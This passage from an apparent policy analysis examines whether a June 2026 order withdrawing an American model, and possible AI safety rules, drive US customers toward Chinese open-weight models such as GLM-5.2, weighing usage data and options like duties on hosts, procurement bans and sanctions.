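The June 2026 order was an export control rather than safety regulation in the usual sense, but it affected customers in the way critics of safety rules fear. Officials worried about a model's safeguards, and the model was unavailable for 18 days. If regulation sends customers to Chinese models, one would expect to see that in this case.

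Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. It published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, includes the words "no regional limits, technical access without borders."

Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence, but Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, says the two events were not strictly connected. Training a model with 753 billion parameters takes a long time, so Z.ai must have started long before the order. It could still have chosen the release date and written the slogan after the order. Either way, the slogan is evidence of what Z.ai hoped customers would want, but it doesn't show that any switched.

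The usage figures for the period are these:

| Period | Whose usage | Chinese position on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| May, before the order | All users | More than 60 percent of tokens |
| Week to 15 June, as the withdrawal began | All users | Four of the five most-used models |
| First week of July, just after it ended | American companies | 63 percent of tokens |
| Later in July | American companies | About 58 percent |
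| July | All users | Nearly two-thirds |

The May figure comes from PixelMind AI, a little-known site repeating CNBC's reporting, and the June ranking comes from NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, which repeats the Financial Times's. Among all users, Chinese models gained at most a few percentage points between May and July, and they had already taken the lead months before the order.

The figures for American companies seem to support the claim more. On 7 July, CNBC reported a peak of 46 percent, and Wallstreetcn's figure for the first week of July is 17 points higher. But the two reports may have counted differently, and that week included the Independence Day holiday, when many office workers are off work while automated agents keep running. And if fear of losing access caused the jump, it is odd that the share slipped within weeks.

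MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that GLM-5.2's daily token use on one developer platform rose about 27-fold in the model's first full week, while its number of customers grew by about 80 percent. Average use per customer therefore rose about fifteenfold, which accounts for most of the growth. The figures do not show whether any of those customers had used Fable 5.

The order did not cover Claude Opus 4.8, so customers who lost Fable 5 also had a substitute from the same supplier that was better than GLM-5.2. On a test of business documents described in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and Fable 5 scored 1,587.

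A proper test would follow the accounts that were using Fable 5 on 11 June, see which models they used during the withdrawal, and check whether they came back in July. OpenRouter and Anthropic could each do this for their own customers, but neither appears to have published such an analysis. The available data show no clear effect of the withdrawal on usage, though the trend could hide a small or slow one. For example, a foreign ministry that lost trust in American suppliers in June might not sign a different contract until the following year.

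### When a rule restricts only the American model

The competitive claim is most persuasive for rules that can stop a release. Suppose the Frontier Act passes and the commerce secretary suspends an American model because it is too good at breaking into computer systems. Seven months later, a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Americans can download the Chinese model but cannot buy the American one, so the American lab loses those sales and attackers can still get the capability.

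Nolan makes the same point about the June order, which switched off an American model in an evening but could not have recalled weights a Chinese company had already published. In an analysis of OpenRouter's data, Park also sees a contradiction in restricting American models while businesses freely adopt Chinese ones. This matters to supporters of safety rules because such a rule could fail to improve safety as well as harm American companies.

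The argument is weaker against today's state laws. California could hardly collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American business, but a model like GLM-5.2 may not reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Z.ai would therefore need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use.

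An American startup that trained the same model would also fall below the threshold. The difference in treatment therefore depends partly on whether a developer is very large, and it would narrow if Chinese labs trained models as large as the American ones.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

Legislators could reduce the inequality by regulating the American companies that run Chinese models. Anyone may download GLM-5.2, but few can run it easily. The file takes up 1.51 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires 19 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about ten for a version compressed to half the size. Most customers will therefore pay a host to run it, and American courts could penalize a host in the United States that broke the rules.

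A law could bar hosts from selling access to a frontier model unless its developer has published a safety framework or an independent party has tested the model. Hosts could share the cost of a single test, because they all run the same weights. CAISI, the government body that evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, already does similar work.

But a host cannot report on how another company trained its model, and it may not have the expertise to test for biological weapons risks. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models, so without a high threshold the duty could create more paperwork than small hosts can handle. It would also hurt American open-weight developers. According to Mint, the research firm PitchBook argues that audits and regulatory complexity could keep open-weight startups out of the market.

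Such a law also would not cover anyone who rents a foreign server or buys enough chips to run the model privately. Legislators could reach private users by regulating deployers, for example by requiring banks and power companies to use only tested models in critical systems. That would make the most dangerous uses safer, but it would slow American adoption.

### Procurement rules and bans

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. These measures mainly address the risk that DeepSeek's own app sends information to China. They do not stop a private company in Texas from running DeepSeek's weights on an American server, and DeepSeek became the most popular choice among American companies on OpenRouter in 2026.

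A broader procurement rule could bar public agencies from buying any product built on a Chinese model. The rule would be easy to announce but hard to apply, because a product with an American name may contain an adapted version of Qwen. In the BestHub figures, 63 percent of newly adapted models are built on Chinese base models. Agencies would first have to make suppliers disclose what their products are built on, and that disclosure would be useful even without a ban.

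Washington could also use sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction foreign models built on stolen American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Such sanctions would fit a Chinese lab that illicitly distilled an American model better than one that had only skipped an American safety test. The Entity List is of little help here. BIS added Zhipu to it in January 2025, but the list restricts what Americans may send to the company and does not stop them from using what it publishes.

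An outright ban on Chinese weights would protect American labs' domestic sales the most, but it would also be the most expensive option. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that leading Chinese models were 60 to 90 percent cheaper than their American counterparts, and businesses would lose those savings. The ban would also face a legal challenge over informational materials, as the Fable 5 order did. Courts blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly on those grounds in 2020, but whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. The ban would not stop companies in other countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia, from choosing the cheaper Chinese models.

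These drawbacks make a ban a poor addition to a disclosure law, which gives Chinese labs almost no advantage. The case for imposing duties on model hosts is stronger where the government can suspend American releases, because customers could otherwise get around a suspension by using an equivalent Chinese model.

### Lost revenue and lasting influence

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would cost American labs revenue, but that Chinese labs would not necessarily gain it. If a company that spends $1 million a year on Claude moved to GLM-5.2 on an American host at a tenth of the price, Anthropic would lose $1 million a year and the host would gain $100,000. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, might get nothing, because its licence lets anyone run the model without paying. Other customers would switch to a different American lab, choose a cheaper American model, or wait.

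The distinction matters because Chinese labs need revenue to buy computing power. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are all unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Popularity can help them attract investors but does not give them chips. ChinaTalk's point means the harm would be smaller, but American labs would still be worse off because they use their sales to pay for research.

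The opposing view is that China gains influence from its models even when it earns nothing from them. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70 percent of adapted models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones, and describes open weights as a geopolitical position for Beijing. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen.

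Chinese models can carry China's political controls abroad, because the country's standard tests a model's output before any filter is applied. Developers can train some of these controls out, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, but a government with few engineers may not try. Officials and programmers who learn on one family of models may also stay with it out of habit.

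How long the influence lasts depends on how easily users can switch models, and developers on the OpenRouter marketplace can switch easily by changing a setting. DeepSeek fell to seventh place there in March 2026 and was first again by June. Aubakirova and colleagues found that American models had the most loyal groups of users in 2025. In some groups of early Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro users, about 40 percent were still active after five months. DeepSeek had no comparably stable group, although some of its users left and came back. Replacing Qwen in a national system built on it would be harder than changing a setting on OpenRouter.

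Beijing could also make Chinese models less attractive to customers. Park reports in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* that Chinese authorities were considering limits on open releases. Under such limits, users could keep the weights they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for newer ones.
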